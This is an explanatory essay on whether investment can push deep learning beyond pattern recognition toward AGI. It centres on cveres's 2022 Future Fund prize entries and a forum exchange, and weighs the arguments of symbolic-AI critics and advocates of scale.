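# Can heavy investment take current AI techniques beyond pattern recognition?

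## The question and the 2022 exchange that posed it

Most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI) relies on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on examples. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, example by example, until it rarely makes errors, so nobody has to write out the rules for telling a cat from a dog. Since about 2012 this method has produced systems that label photographs, translate, hold conversations and write computer code, and companies have spent heavily on it.

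Researchers disagree about how far current AI techniques can go. Some hold that these systems only recognise patterns, meaning they produce an output because the input resembles training examples, without applying a rule that holds for every case. If so, more money buys better pattern recognition and little else. Others expect that these techniques, or new ones funded by the same investment, will lead to reasoning and eventually to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

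A short exchange in October 2022 put this disagreement in terms of money. It took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good with limited resources. A user called cveres had posted an essay against the belief that AGI was near. In it, cveres wrote that optimists in the late 1950s had also extrapolated from rapid early progress, and that deep learning gave no better reason to do so now. A commenter, whom cveres addressed as Noah, found the argument hard to follow and doubted that it answered the practical question. Noah wrote that the funders and industry giants were serious and that research organisations were savvy: "They will look at other ideas and probably are right now." In the thread's last comment, cveres replied that the aim had been to show that, "no matter how much money is thrown at it by serious people", AI would stay at pattern recognition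 for the foreseeable future.

The handle cveres very probably belongs to Csaba Veres, an information scientist at the University of Bergen. *A Précis of Language Models are not Models of Language* (Veres, 2022) makes the same case and shares a passage on the history of programming languages almost word for word with cveres's first forum essay. A longer version, *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (Veres, 2021), came out the year before. Without a statement that the two are the same person, it is safer to use the handle. The commenter appears in the exchange under a first name only.

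### The prize and its estimates

cveres was writing for a competition. On 23 September 2022 Nick Beckstead announced it for the Future Fund, a grant-making fund tied to the cryptocurrency company FTX. The fund considered AI the development most likely to change humanity's course this century, and it wanted outsiders to attack that assumption. The announcement allowed that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow" might be the truth, and cveres (2022), in *My argument against AGI*, set out to persuade the judges of exactly that. The contest's index page, EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022), lists five posts by cveres between 6 and 26 October.

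| | Beckstead's estimate | Estimate that would earn $500,000 | cveres's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | close to zero |
| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | close to zero |

An entrant who moved the 2043 figure below 3% or above 75% could win $1.5 million, so cveres was competing for the top prize. In the original title of the first essay, cveres put the probability at zero. Readers objected that nobody should be that certain of anything, and cveres changed the wording to "extremely low". In later comments, cveres settled on "approximately Zero" for both AGI by 2100 and companies run entirely by AI.

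The fund's percentages were Beckstead's own betting odds, not the output of a detailed model. They work out at about one percentage point a year until 2043 and about 0.7 a year after that, with the remaining 40% for later or never. Beckstead argued that computers should eventually be able to do what brains do and that hardware and algorithms would probably keep improving. Beckstead also cited a rough statistical method that does not use the details of the technology and had already given 8% by 2036. Because of progress in deep learning, Beckstead did not rule out AGI within five or ten years, but this progress did not move the estimate far from what the other considerations suggested.

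cveres attacked the belief that deep learning is a better route to general intelligence than the AI of the 1950s. Beckstead's 20% estimate depended only partly on that belief, so even a sound argument against it would have a limited effect on the estimate. Someone could accept everything cveres wrote about deep learning and still put the chance of AGI by 2043 well above zero, reasoning that researchers have two decades to find something else. Noah wrote more or less this.

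No judge ruled on it, because FTX filed for bankruptcy before the contest closed and the Future Fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably go unpaid. Another funder, Open Philanthropy (2023), asked again about AGI by 2043 in a smaller contest, which awarded $225,000 across six winning entries.

### Networks, language models and symbol systems

A neural network is a large collection of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and fires, or sends a signal on, if the total exceeds a threshold. Take a unit with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and a threshold of 1.5. With weights of 1 and 2, it fires when only the second input is 1, because the total is 2. Suppose the trainer wants it to fire only when both inputs are 1. Training lowers the second weight to 1, so that either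 input alone gives a total of 1, which is too low, while both together give 2. Deep learning adjusts billions of weights in this way, for tasks where nobody could choose them by hand.

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of text. After "The dog chased the cat but it got", a good model gives a high probability to "away", a lower one to "tired" and almost none to "Tuesday". Developers usually train it further, for instance to follow instructions. Program code is also text, so the same kind of model can write software.

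A symbol system applies explicit rules to symbols according to their form. Logic is the standard example. "A and B" implies A, whatever A and B stand for, so "the moon is made of green cheese and cows chew cud" implies "the moon is made of green cheese." The inference is valid even though the moon is made of rock, because the rule depends only on the form of the sentence. When cveres gave this inference to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, it answered that the inference was false. Programming languages such as Python are also symbol systems, since a written grammar determines which lines of code are legal.

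Veres illustrates the contrast with an example from Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, three founders of deep learning. A neural network represents "Tuesday" and "Thursday" as two long lists of numbers. Because the lists are similar, the words have similar effects on the network's later computations, which makes the network flexible. A symbol system represents the words as two different marks with nothing in common, so somebody has to write a rule if they should behave alike. The system gets its reliability from such rules.

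Artificial neural networks can represent symbolic computations. The unit described above, for example, computes the logical "and" when both weights are 1. cveres readily accepted that networks can do this and that early ones did. The dispute is over whether large networks learn to do it by training on examples.

### What would count as getting past pattern recognition

The phrase has at least three meanings, and the 2022 discussions slid from one to another.

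The most modest sense of going beyond pattern recognition is success on problems unlike anything in the training data, which researchers call generalisation. They can test for it without examining the model's internals, as long as they know roughly what the training data contained. As one such test, cveres proposed asking what "it" refers to in "The dog chased the cat but it got away" and "The dog chased the cat but it tripped and fell". Answering correctly takes some knowledge of how chases go, and cveres had not found a language model that could do it reliably. Another forum reader gave GPT-3 each sentence five times and reported that all ten answers were correct. The same reader complained that critics stop counting an ability once a model learns it. cveres conceded that a list of failures is a weak argument, and argued instead from how models produce their correct answers.

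That question is about whether the system follows rules internally, which is harder to test. A system that applies the rule "A and B, therefore A" will give the same verdict whether the subject is cheese, cows or nonsense words. The reader who had tried the dog and the cat tested this too. GPT-3 accepted the inference about "blurbles" and "znurgs" only when given a few worked examples, and it still rejected the one about the moon. When the reader asked for a step-by-step explanation, the answers were right a little less than half the time, and the reader concluded that GPT-3 was sometimes right by luck. Answers that change with the subject matter are decent evidence that a system is not following the rule. Consistently right answers are weaker evidence that it is, because a network can write correct Python without using Python's grammar, which was cveres's main point. To settle the question,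 researchers have to examine the network's internal workings.

The prize was about the full range of human thought. Beckstead defined AGI by its economic effect. It would exist if, for any job a human can do, including running a whole company, some computer program could do it for $25 an hour or less. AI that transformed the world as deeply as that would also count, even if people kept a few jobs. The definition doesn't depend on how the programs work.

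Answering yes for one of these meanings does not settle the others. A pocket calculator follows rules perfectly but could not manage a shop, and a network might solve new problems by some internal method that no logician would recognise as a rule. cveres therefore needed to show that a machine's abilities depend on how it works inside, and tried to do so in *My argument against AGI*, in a long discussion with a commenter also called Noah, very probably the same person. cveres granted that chess programs play superbly by searching more positions than any human could, but argued that general skills are different. For example, someone who sees Winston Churchill's face in the sand concludes that a person drew it, not that an ant happened to crawl that way. cveres thought that finding the best explanation, like planning anything complicated, would require machines that work to some extent on the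 same principles as the mind. Noah saw no reason to believe this, because AI researchers want the functional equivalent of a human ability, and a machine can have that without working as people do.

cveres backed the bridge with examples and never with a general argument, so it is the part of the case most exposed to later events. A machine that plans well and invents things, by whatever means, would do it serious damage.

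### Which techniques, and by when

"Current techniques" is equally ambiguous. In the narrow sense, it means training larger networks on more data with the same method, which in 2022 was predicting the next piece of text. In the broad sense, it covers whatever the laboratories use today. That includes reasoning models, which learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. It also includes the harness, the ordinary software that gives a model tools, memory and checks on its work.

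Under the broad reading, it is unclear how to count a language model that writes a program, runs it and uses the result, because that system combines a neural network with a traditional symbol system. If it succeeds where the network alone fails, one person can say that deep learning has overcome the limit and another that the laboratories had to add something else. cveres's first essay denied that deep learning would lead to AGI even with a symbol system added, but called the combination potentially very powerful. In the comments, cveres allowed that intelligent machines might arrive one day, but not from the kind of deep learning behind the successes of the time, such as transformers, the network design on which GPT-3 is built. cveres would have supported work on networks that handle symbols properly, but thought that the main laboratories were not investing in that direction. Noah believed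 they were.

LeCun's views show that the answer depends on whether "current AI techniques" means large language models or neural networks in general. In 2022 cveres mainly criticized LeCun, who had argued jointly with the philosopher Jacob Browning that a neural network can learn to manipulate symbols from examples, with no rules built in. In April 2026 LeCun told an audience that large language models are not the future of AI and that human-like intelligence needs a new approach, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). The two statements are consistent, because someone can give up on language models and still believe in neural networks.

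"The foreseeable future" has no date, but cveres gave one elsewhere. In the post of 10 October 2022, cveres predicted that within ten years, by October 2032, everyone would realise that deep learning struggles with planning and creativity, and that AI would "look pretty silly (again)". A little over four of those years had passed by December 2026. The Future Fund's dates are later still, and evidence from 2026 cannot settle whether AGI will exist in 2043, but it can show whether the barrier is where cveres put it. According to cveres, deep learning does well where a symbol system has produced many examples to learn from, as with language and Python, and badly where such examples are missing.

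cveres holds that networks trained on examples imitate the products of reasoning without reasoning, and that spending more on them will not change that. Noah holds that well-funded organisations are not committed to one method and will look for others. A third view, absent from the exchange but present elsewhere in the contest, is that enough learning from examples produces reasoning. One entrant, who thought deep learning had already captured much of intelligence with very little effort, put the median date for AGI at about 2030. cveres and Noah could both be right if today's networks have a limit that well-funded organisations overcome with other methods. The third view conflicts with cveres's because it implies that the limit does not exist.

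## The argument that money cannot remove the limit

cveres needed three posts to get the argument into a form that readers could follow. The third, *My argument against AGI*, breaks it into numbered points. In plainer words, they come to this:

1. Early AI researchers assumed that thinking consists of applying rules to symbols. They built machines on that assumption, and none of the machines became generally intelligent.
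2. Deep learning does without such rules and has been far more successful.
3. Its supporters conclude that human thought is not symbolic either. Networks resemble the brain, so they should get further than symbolic AI did.
4. But networks also write grammatical Python. If a network's success at a task showed that the task is not symbolic, Python would not be a symbol system. It certainly is one, because people wrote its grammar.
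5. A network's success at a task therefore reveals nothing about the competence that people bring to it.
6. The reason for expecting deep learning to outdo symbolic AI is gone, and only "faith and marketing" remain.

The fourth point is a reductio ad absurdum: cveres takes an inference made by real opponents and rejects it because it leads to something plainly false. Hinton, accepting the Turing Award, called the success of machine translation the final nail in the coffin of symbolic AI. Browning and LeCun argued that most complex human abilities rest on simulating what might happen, and that symbols are largely a cultural invention, like maps and rituals. One counterexample is enough to refute an inference, and Python is a good one against Hinton's remark.

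### Two ways to write Python

The theory behind the argument dates from 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn criticised the neural networks of the day. They accepted that networks represent things, but objected to how networks process those representations. In a classical symbol system, an operation depends on the structure of an expression. To get from "P and Q" to P, the system picks out the left-hand part, however long that part is. According to Veres, a network has no such part to pick out. It settles into a state that represents P because training adjusted its weights to match how P and "P and Q" were associated in the examples.

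Veres concludes that the network should fail when P and Q are complicated formulas that were not in its training data. By the same reasoning, a network that has learned to infer P from "P and Q" should be unable to infer "P and Q" from P and Q given separately, unless it is trained to do that too. In a 2018 experiment that supported the general worry, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks on commands in a small artificial language, such as "jump around left twice". Their best accuracy was 99.9% on new commands that resembled the old ones, but only 20.8% on commands longer than any in training, although the same rules generated both.

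Steven Pinker and Alan Prince, also writing in 1988, distinguished networks that implement rules from networks that replace them. A simple example of the first kind is a network that has learned to produce strings such as ab, aabb and aaabbb, with as many b's as a's, by using some of its units as counters. A programmer would also use counters for this task. Pinker and Prince called a network "eliminative" if nobody can match its workings to the steps of any such procedure. The rules are then at best a rough description of what the network does.

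cveres used the distinction to build a dilemma. Suppose a language model has learned Python's grammar. It then implements rules that people had already written down, and teaches nobody anything new about Python. Suppose instead that it has not learned the grammar. It is then mimicking a symbol system, and may be mimicking human language in the same way. When cveres put this to LeCun on Twitter, LeCun called it "ridiculous", which cveres took as a sign that LeCun had no winning reply.

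Veres thought mimicry was the likelier explanation, and the evidence from 2021 supported this view. On one set of programming problems, GPT-Neo made syntax errors in only 3% of its solutions to the easiest problems and about 5% of its solutions to the hardest. Yet the best of the four models tested fully solved just 3.9% of the easiest problems and none of the hardest. Codex, OpenAI's programming model, made a typical mistake when asked for a program to decide whether a number is prime. One of its programs looked for divisors from 2 upwards and classified the number as prime if it found none. The number 1 has no divisors in that range, so the program classified it as prime, although the request had listed 1 as not prime.

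In a more telling experiment, reported by Veres, Austin and colleagues asked a model to predict a program's output in two cases. The model got both right 8.6% of the time when given the program, and 10.2% when given only an example input and its output. An example of what the answers looked like helped the model more than the code did.

The same researchers also found that performance on basic programming problems improved fairly steadily as models grew, which fits poorly with the idea of a fixed limit. Their smallest model, with 244 million weights, solved fewer than 5% of the problems, while the largest, with 137 billion, solved about 60% in at least one attempt. In 2021, spending more could therefore already produce models that wrote working programs, not just grammatically correct ones.

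### The grammar rule and the green cheese

Python's manual sets out the grammar in a notation that the IBM programmer John Backus devised, taking inspiration from Noam Chomsky's theory of human language. cveres's first essay used the rule for "if" statements. Without the branches for "else", it reads:

```
if_stmt ::= "if" assignment_expression ":" suite
assignment_expression ::= [identifier ":="] expression
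```

An "if" statement consists of the word "if", an assignment expression, a colon and a block of instructions. The square brackets mark an optional part, in which the programmer names the value of the expression. Python 3.8 introduced this option, following a proposal dated 28 February 2018. A programmer can write `if (n := len(a)) > 10:`, which measures the list `a` once, stores its length as `n` and compares it with 10.

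A model trained mainly on older code, cveres argued, cannot determine that `if (n := len(a)) > 10:` is legal, while a programmer can look up the rule. Showing the model some new code might help, but that code may contain mistakes, because students often write `=` where the rule requires `:=`. Anyone with the grammar can see that `if (n = len(a)) > 10:` is wrong, but a model that has only examples has no rule for identifying the mistakes.

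The example shows clearly that a rule determines whether a form is valid even if nobody has used it yet. It is weaker as a barrier to progress, because the grammar is itself text. Developers can train a model on the manual or include the relevant page in its input, and a harness can run each line through Python's checker. Programmers have also used `:=` in plenty of code since then, so a fair test today would need a rule invented after the model's training. If Veres is right about how networks work, a model that reads such a rule for the first time should fail to apply it to new cases.

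The sentence about the moon tests the use of a logical rule without introducing new notation. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. In "if A and B, then A", the first part cannot be true unless A is true, so the implication is never false. After GPT-3 failed on the sentence about the moon, cveres tried again, first telling it that it was an expert in logic. GPT-3 replied that the moon is not made of green cheese and that the implication is therefore false.

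The reader who retested GPT-3 under cveres's second post, *Don't expect AGI anytime soon*, got mixed results:

| What GPT-3 had to judge | Help it received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What "it" means when the cat "got away" | An instruction to act as a language expert | 5 of 5 correct |
| What "it" means when the dog "tripped and fell" | The same instruction | 5 of 5 correct |
| "A and B, so A" with nonsense words | None beyond a professor's role | Wrong |
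| "A and B, so A" with nonsense words | Worked examples | Correct |
| "A and B, so A" with the moon and the cows | Worked examples | Wrong |
| "A and B, so A" with the moon and the cows | Worked examples and a request for steps | 3 of 6 printed answers marked correct |

In one run, GPT-3 even answered that the claim about the moon does not imply itself. Two of the three step-by-step answers that the reader marked wrong began with the statement that the inference was correct. One of these contradicted itself in the next sentence, and the other added that the claim about the cows had to be true as well. In both, the explanation did not match the verdict, as one would expect from a system that had learned the wording of logical explanations but not the logic.

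That is decent evidence about GPT-3, though it rests on a handful of answers. cveres then weakened part of it on LessWrong, a forum where cveres had also posted *Don't expect AGI anytime soon*. A commenter asked why people make errors if they reason with symbols, and cveres answered that errors are a side issue because symbolic and non-symbolic systems both make them. If so, GPT-3's wrong answer about the moon cannot show on its own that GPT-3 lacks symbols. The way its answers changed with the subject is better evidence.

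The LessWrong commenter explained such results differently, suggesting that networks might already do a fuzzy kind of symbolic reasoning that works for a few steps and then breaks down because they could not loop back and think for longer. The commenter expected networks to get much further if somebody found a way to add a loop. Reasoning models have roughly this kind of loop, since each step they write becomes part of the input for the next.

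### From hybrids to money

By 2022 many of deep learning's leading figures agreed that it would need some form of symbolic reasoning to plan. cveres therefore had to show that two kinds of hybrid, combining deep learning with symbolic reasoning, would fail too.

LeCun and Browning expected networks to learn a new kind of symbol handling from examples. One reason for preferring this to the old kind was that deep learning had supposedly shown classical symbols to be the wrong model of the mind. The Python example removes that reason, because if we can't infer anything about the underlying competence from success at a task, deep learning's successes are not evidence for new symbols over old ones.

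The other kind of hybrid adds classical rules to a network, as Marcus recommends. In the first essay, cveres concluded that this would "apparently" not produce AGI either. The evidence for that conclusion is thin. It is mostly the failure of symbolic AI in earlier decades, when systems had nothing like deep learning to supply them with knowledge from messy data. The Python example helps the case for the classical hybrid, because it removes deep learning as supposed proof that thought is not symbolic. cveres even stated in the first essay that networks really need a symbol manipulation system. In a later comment, cveres claimed that no current proposal for symbols was any good for AGI, "So that kills AGI," but this claim would rule out only the current proposals.

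cveres never wrote out the step from here to money, but it is possible to reconstruct it. A funder can pay for larger versions of the existing method or for a search for something else. Larger networks will imitate the products of reasoning more closely and still lack the competence. A search needs a direction, and, as cveres put it, "for a funding agency it is not nearly clear enough where that direction is." What holds the field back is then ignorance, which a bigger budget does not cure.

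This is reasonable advice for a foundation choosing grants, and cveres suggested an alternative in systems designed to supplement human intelligence, which the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider had proposed in 1960. But it does not establish that money is irrelevant. Funders often pay several groups to try incompatible ideas because nobody knows which is right. cveres argued only that no direction is clear enough to back, which is a much weaker claim than that no amount of money will help.

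### Does a probability near zero follow?

Someone who loses a reason for optimism should return to what they believed before they had it. The rough statistical method that Beckstead cited gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Suppose someone starts there, at odds of 8 to 92, and thinks deep learning's successes are twice as likely if AGI is near as if it is far off. Their odds become 16 to 92, a probability of about 15%. If cveres is right that the successes are not evidence either way, they should not have doubled the odds, and their estimate goes back to 8%. To get below 1%, they would need evidence that is about nine times as likely if AGI is far off as if it is near.

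cveres's main answer was that the burden lies with the optimists, since there is "no principled reason" to expect general intelligence any time soon. The history of failed forecasts supports some caution. In 1960 the US Air Force estimated that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980, and optimists at the time took this to be only 20 years off. But cveres drew a different lesson at the end of the first essay, writing that people in 2022 were no better placed than Licklider to predict whether AGI was 10 or 500 years away.

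If every year between those two figures is equally likely, the chance of AGI is about 2% by January 2043 and 14% by January 2100. If instead a wait of 10 to 20 years is as likely as one of 20 to 40 or 40 to 80, a common way to express ignorance about the scale of a quantity, the chances are about 18% and 52%, close to the 20% and 60% that cveres was attacking. cveres presumably did not mean the figures as exact limits, but someone who cannot say whether AGI will take 10 years or 500 has no basis for putting the probability for 2100 near zero.

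*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), an entry in Open Philanthropy's later contest, argues for a low number better than cveres did. It breaks the event into many necessary steps and multiplies their probabilities. The event requires AI to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, so even a superhuman AGI would not count if it were expensive. Multiplication lowers such estimates quickly. For example, ten steps with a 60% chance each, given that the earlier ones have happened, leave only 0.6%. Readers can dispute the list of steps or any of the numbers, whereas cveres gave no comparable breakdown.

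A deeper problem affects both the argument about limits and the probability. Veres considered the Python argument more durable than older attacks on neural networks because it starts from what networks can do. Earlier critics had proved that the simple networks of their time could not perform certain tasks, and their criticism no longer applied once somebody built better networks. An argument that starts from success cannot be overturned in that way, but it also gives no grounds for predicting failure. If a network can write Python without a programmer's competence, it might do accounts or run a company without a manager's competence. If the network has in fact learned the rules, then learning from examples can produce symbolic reasoning, as the optimists hoped. An engineer can accept either possibility, and the dilemma is a problem only for someone who wants networks to explain the human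 mind.

A forum reader pointed out a related flaw, that a model that writes correct Python is surely more likely to have learned the grammar than one that cannot. cveres then reworded the claim to say that we can learn nothing about the rules from a model that writes Python without any operations matching them. That is true, but it assumes that such operations are absent, which nobody had shown in 2022.

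### Minds, brains and machines

cveres's argument from mimicry to a limit on what machines can do depends on the premise that general intelligence must work somewhat as the mind does. A commenter called Charles complained that cveres had slipped this premise in without a tight argument. cveres replied, "I don't think I said that", and promised to correct it if so. But cveres did say it in the discussion with Noah, at least about complex planning and inferring the best explanation.

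Another example was satisfiability, the problem of whether a logical formula can be made true by choosing true or false for each of its variables. "(A or B) and not A" is true when A is false and B is true, while "A and not A" is never true. According to cveres, deep learning "can't even ask the question". But ordinary software has solved large satisfiability problems for decades, using searches that no person could carry out. cveres could reply that this software manipulates symbols, which is the principle at stake. But then the requirement is only that some part of the machine manipulate symbols, and a language model that can call the software meets it.

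Philosophers still argue about this premise. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) predicts that AI will combine superhuman abilities in some domains with subhuman ones in others, in patterns unfamiliar from people. If this is right, we can infer little about a machine's other abilities from its failure at elementary logic, or about its ability to plan from its success at programming. cveres would agree about planning. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) attacks a commentary in *Nature* that declared AGI already here because of what language models can do. Salvaggio traces the claim to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on how a system functions, not on what it is made of. The Future Fund's definition of AGI avoided the question of what it takes to have a mind.

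One reader raised a separate difficulty by restating the argument with "biological learning" in place of deep learning. The brain is a mass of neurons without explicit rules, yet it produces human intelligence. If networks of neurons can acquire symbolic thought, why couldn't artificial ones?

cveres gave several replies. The reductio concerned Python, whose workings people know completely, whereas nobody knows how the brain handles symbols. This is a fair defence of the reductio, but it leaves the question about artificial networks unanswered. cveres also pointed to differences between the two kinds of network. Deep learning relies on backpropagation, a procedure that works backwards from an error to adjust every weight, and cveres considered this completely implausible in a brain. The reader accepted that there are differences and asked which of them prevents symbolic thought.

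The most specific answer, from cveres, was about where a network stores information. Early networks could assign one unit to each variable, so the same unit stood for A wherever A appeared. This let them handle symbols, but they generalised badly. Modern networks represent each item as a pattern spread over many units, which helps them generalise but makes it hard, perhaps impossible, to reserve units for variables. Researchers can at least look for this mechanism inside a trained network. cveres did not claim that the answer settled the matter, and admitted having no biological account of how brains handle symbols. The argument from brains leaves cveres with a claim about the networks of 2022 and the directions laboratories were then pursuing, rather than about what networks can ever learn.

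### What cveres predicted

In *Don't expect AGI anytime soon*, a commenter remarked that the real disagreement came down to a single sentence, in which cveres said that mimicry "will take you a long way, but not all the way." The reason cveres offered was the lack of examples to learn from outside areas such as language and Python. From this and the surrounding comments come several predictions that later evidence can confirm or refute:

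- **Long programs.** Deep learning models without symbols cannot write long, complex Python programs, because these require planning. By cveres's account, LeCun had admitted as much about the models of the time.
- **Planning.** Deep learning will go on struggling with it, including the kind of planning that running a company takes.
- **Creativity.** cveres expected programs that generate "amazing video productions" and did not regard these as intelligent, so attractive output would not count against the prediction. A new idea that solved a hard problem presumably would.
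- **Careful reading.** Language models are poor at listing who did what to whom in a passage. As a challenge, cveres posted a garbled newspaper story about the death of an Omaha chief, to be turned into a set of simple facts.
- **Funding.** It will not disappear, because deep learning is useful for analysing data, but it will probably shrink once the enthusiasm dies down.

The prediction about programs is the easiest to check, but Veres's evidence for it had a weakness. When OpenAI's researchers chained simple instructions together, such as putting text in lower case and then removing the vowels, Codex's success rate fell exponentially with the length of the chain. Any system that sometimes makes errors will show this pattern, though Veres thought human programmers would not. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, ten steps in a row succeed about 35% of the time. If each step succeeds 99%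 of the time, all ten succeed about 90% of the time. Failure on long tasks can therefore result from occasional errors at individual steps, in which case a modest gain in reliability makes much longer programs possible.

For planning, the explanation is easier to dispute than the prediction. Examples of good plans may be scarce, but developers can produce more of them where there is a way to check the result. In programming, for example, they can test each attempt and use reinforcement learning to reward the ones that pass. If a shortage of examples is what limits networks, investment can fix the problem in such areas. The prediction is most likely to hold for work where nobody can tell for years whether a plan was good.

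### What other sceptics find missing

Several better-known critics also doubt that deep learning is enough, but each names a missing ingredient that a funder could pay to develop.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl argues that deep learning lacks an understanding of cause and effect. In 2018 he distinguished three levels of inference. The lowest is association, which covers questions such as whether patients who take a certain drug recover more often. The next is intervention, which covers what would happen if doctors gave the drug to everyone. The highest is the counterfactual, which covers whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. Answers at one level do not determine those at the next. For example, if doctors give the drug mainly to mild cases, those who take it may recover more often even if it is useless. Pearl placed deep learning at the level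 of association, where no quantity of patient records can establish what the drug does without assumptions about causes.

The obvious reply is that a system can experiment. A program that learns a game by reinforcement learning intervenes when it makes moves and observes the results. One participant in a forum discussion of Pearl's paper agreed but credited reinforcement learning, with deep learning as a component. The case is harder to make for a language model that learns only from text, although many texts report experiments or explain causes.

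In *Deep Learning*, the psychologist Gary Marcus argues that deep learning lacks anything like the variables of algebra. A person who is told that a "schmister" is a sister over 10 and under 21 can say at once whether they have one. The deep learning systems of 2018 could not learn from such a definition and needed thousands of examples. Marcus also described a program that had mastered the video game Breakout, in which a paddle knocks a ball against a wall of bricks, but failed when researchers moved the paddle to a slightly different height. In a reading test, adding one misleading sentence to each passage cut the average accuracy of 16 models from 75% to 36%. Marcus wanted to keep deep learning and supplement it. The systems he described are now very old, so these results are useful today mainly as a guide to what to test.

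LeCun thinks the missing ingredient is a world model, an internal representation that lets a system predict the results of an action. cveres agreed that language models had none but disagreed with LeCun about how to get one. François Chollet, a software engineer who was then at Google, judges a system by how much experience it needs before it can do something new. By this measure, a machine with a thousand skills may still score badly if each one required a huge amount of data.

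## The view that learning at scale becomes reasoning

Pearl, Marcus and LeCun each name something that deep learning lacks. Other researchers expect networks to learn whatever is missing through training, without anyone building it in. They think a network can learn to apply rules from examples, much as children copy worked sums until they can do new ones. If they are right, money spent on training buys reasoning as well as better pattern recognition.

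This view holds that a network can learn to reason with symbols, and that it will do so mainly because developers give it more computing power and data. LeCun accepts the first claim but rejects the second.

### Symbol use as a learned skill

In 2022 Marcus argued that deep learning had hit a wall, because networks struggle with the strict step-by-step work that algebra requires. Browning and LeCun, in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (2022), replied that critics had announced such walls before. In the 1960s critics pointed to non-linear functions. A single unit can compute "both inputs are 1" but not "exactly one input is 1", whatever its weights. Networks with several layers can compute both, and in the 1980s backpropagation gave researchers a way to train them. Critics then pointed to the difficulty of training, later to the shortage of data and computing power, and later still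 to the need for people to label every example, which GPT-3 avoided by learning from unlabelled text.

This history is a good reason to be careful about declaring that AI has reached a limit. It gives less support to the belief in scale, because new methods removed several of the obstacles. Noah could cite the same history as evidence that researchers find other ideas.

Browning and LeCun also disagree with Marcus about what a system's failures show. DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, could draw a Roman sculpture of a bearded philosopher in glasses and a tropical shirt. Asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, it sometimes drew a pink beagle, or a squirrel in the harness. Marcus, by their account, thinks a system either has symbolic reasoning or lacks it, so these mistakes show that DALL-E lacks it. Browning and LeCun allow that a system can have the skill in part. If the skill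 is partial, training should reduce the errors, but if the mechanism is missing, the errors should persist however large the network grows. The programming models that Veres cited improved fairly steadily with size, which supports Browning and LeCun's view, at least for short programs.

Both sides have claimed Browning and LeCun's essay as support. Marcus's reply in Noema, *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, calls it "a monumental concession" because it accepts that symbol manipulation is vital. In *Don't expect AGI anytime soon*, cveres likewise counted LeCun as an ally who thought deep learning must evolve a symbolic component. Browning and LeCun do concede that much, but not that anybody has to build the component in, which is what Marcus and LeCun were arguing about. The essay also gives little support to believers in scale, since it says that scaling up will not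 produce human-like intelligence and that reinforcement learning isn't enough either. Two months later, Browning and LeCun's *AI and the limits of language* (2022) added that a system trained on words alone will never reach human understanding.

More recent evidence supports the claim that networks can learn symbol use. *Whither Symbols?* (2025) examines three properties that psychologists have traditionally taken as signs of symbol processing in people:

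- **Compositionality**, or combining familiar parts in new ways. An image generator can put a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square.
- **Productivity**, or producing forms that were not in the training data. A language model can write "Brazilianisms" after seeing "Brazil".
- **Inductive biases**, or preferring some explanations of the data to others. After ab, aabb and aaabbb, a learner should favour "as many b's as a's" over a list of just those three strings.

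Modern networks show all three, although basic networks need many examples to learn artificial languages of the last kind. Networks first trained on many such languages need fewer. These results undermine the old argument that a system with these properties must have built-in symbols. It is still unclear whether the networks learned rules or a good substitute for them.

### Hinton's argument from analogy

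Hinton starts from how the brain works. *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) contrasts a tradition that treats step-by-step reasoning as the essence of intelligence with one that starts from learning. Hinton said on the podcast StarTalk (2026) that brains are very good at perception, quite good at reasoning by analogy and "not much good at reasoning", which people can't really do until their teens.

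Hinton thinks that the brain, like an artificial network, represents similar words by similar patterns of activity, and that people use this overlap to make analogies. For example, in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he told Mounk that most men in our culture find "all dogs are male and all cats are female" more natural than the reverse, though both are nonsense and there is no logical reason to prefer either. He thinks deliberate reasoning comes later and uses such intuitions, so researchers who began with logic started at the wrong end.

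If that is how people come to reason, an artificial network could plausibly do the same. But psychologists dispute whether analogy comes before reasoning. *Analogy and the Roots of Creative Intelligence*, in The MIT Press Reader, reports that children begin to think by analogy at about three, without instruction, yet attributes this to a recently evolved system for general reasoning that seems to be specific to humans. Analogy would then depend on reasoning, so Hinton could not treat it as the simpler foundation. However, a network that made good analogies would already have acquired something close to that system. An article in The Psychologist suggests that predicting missing words may lead networks to represent concepts and relations roughly as people do, in a kind of convergent evolution.

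### The case for scale

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes the historical argument for scale in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge into their systems, which helps at first, but then progress stalls and a general method that can use more computing power overtakes them. In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and phonemes, and in vision, learned features replaced hand-made ones. Sutton attributes this pattern to researchers planning as if they will always have the same amount of computing power, when it keeps getting cheaper.

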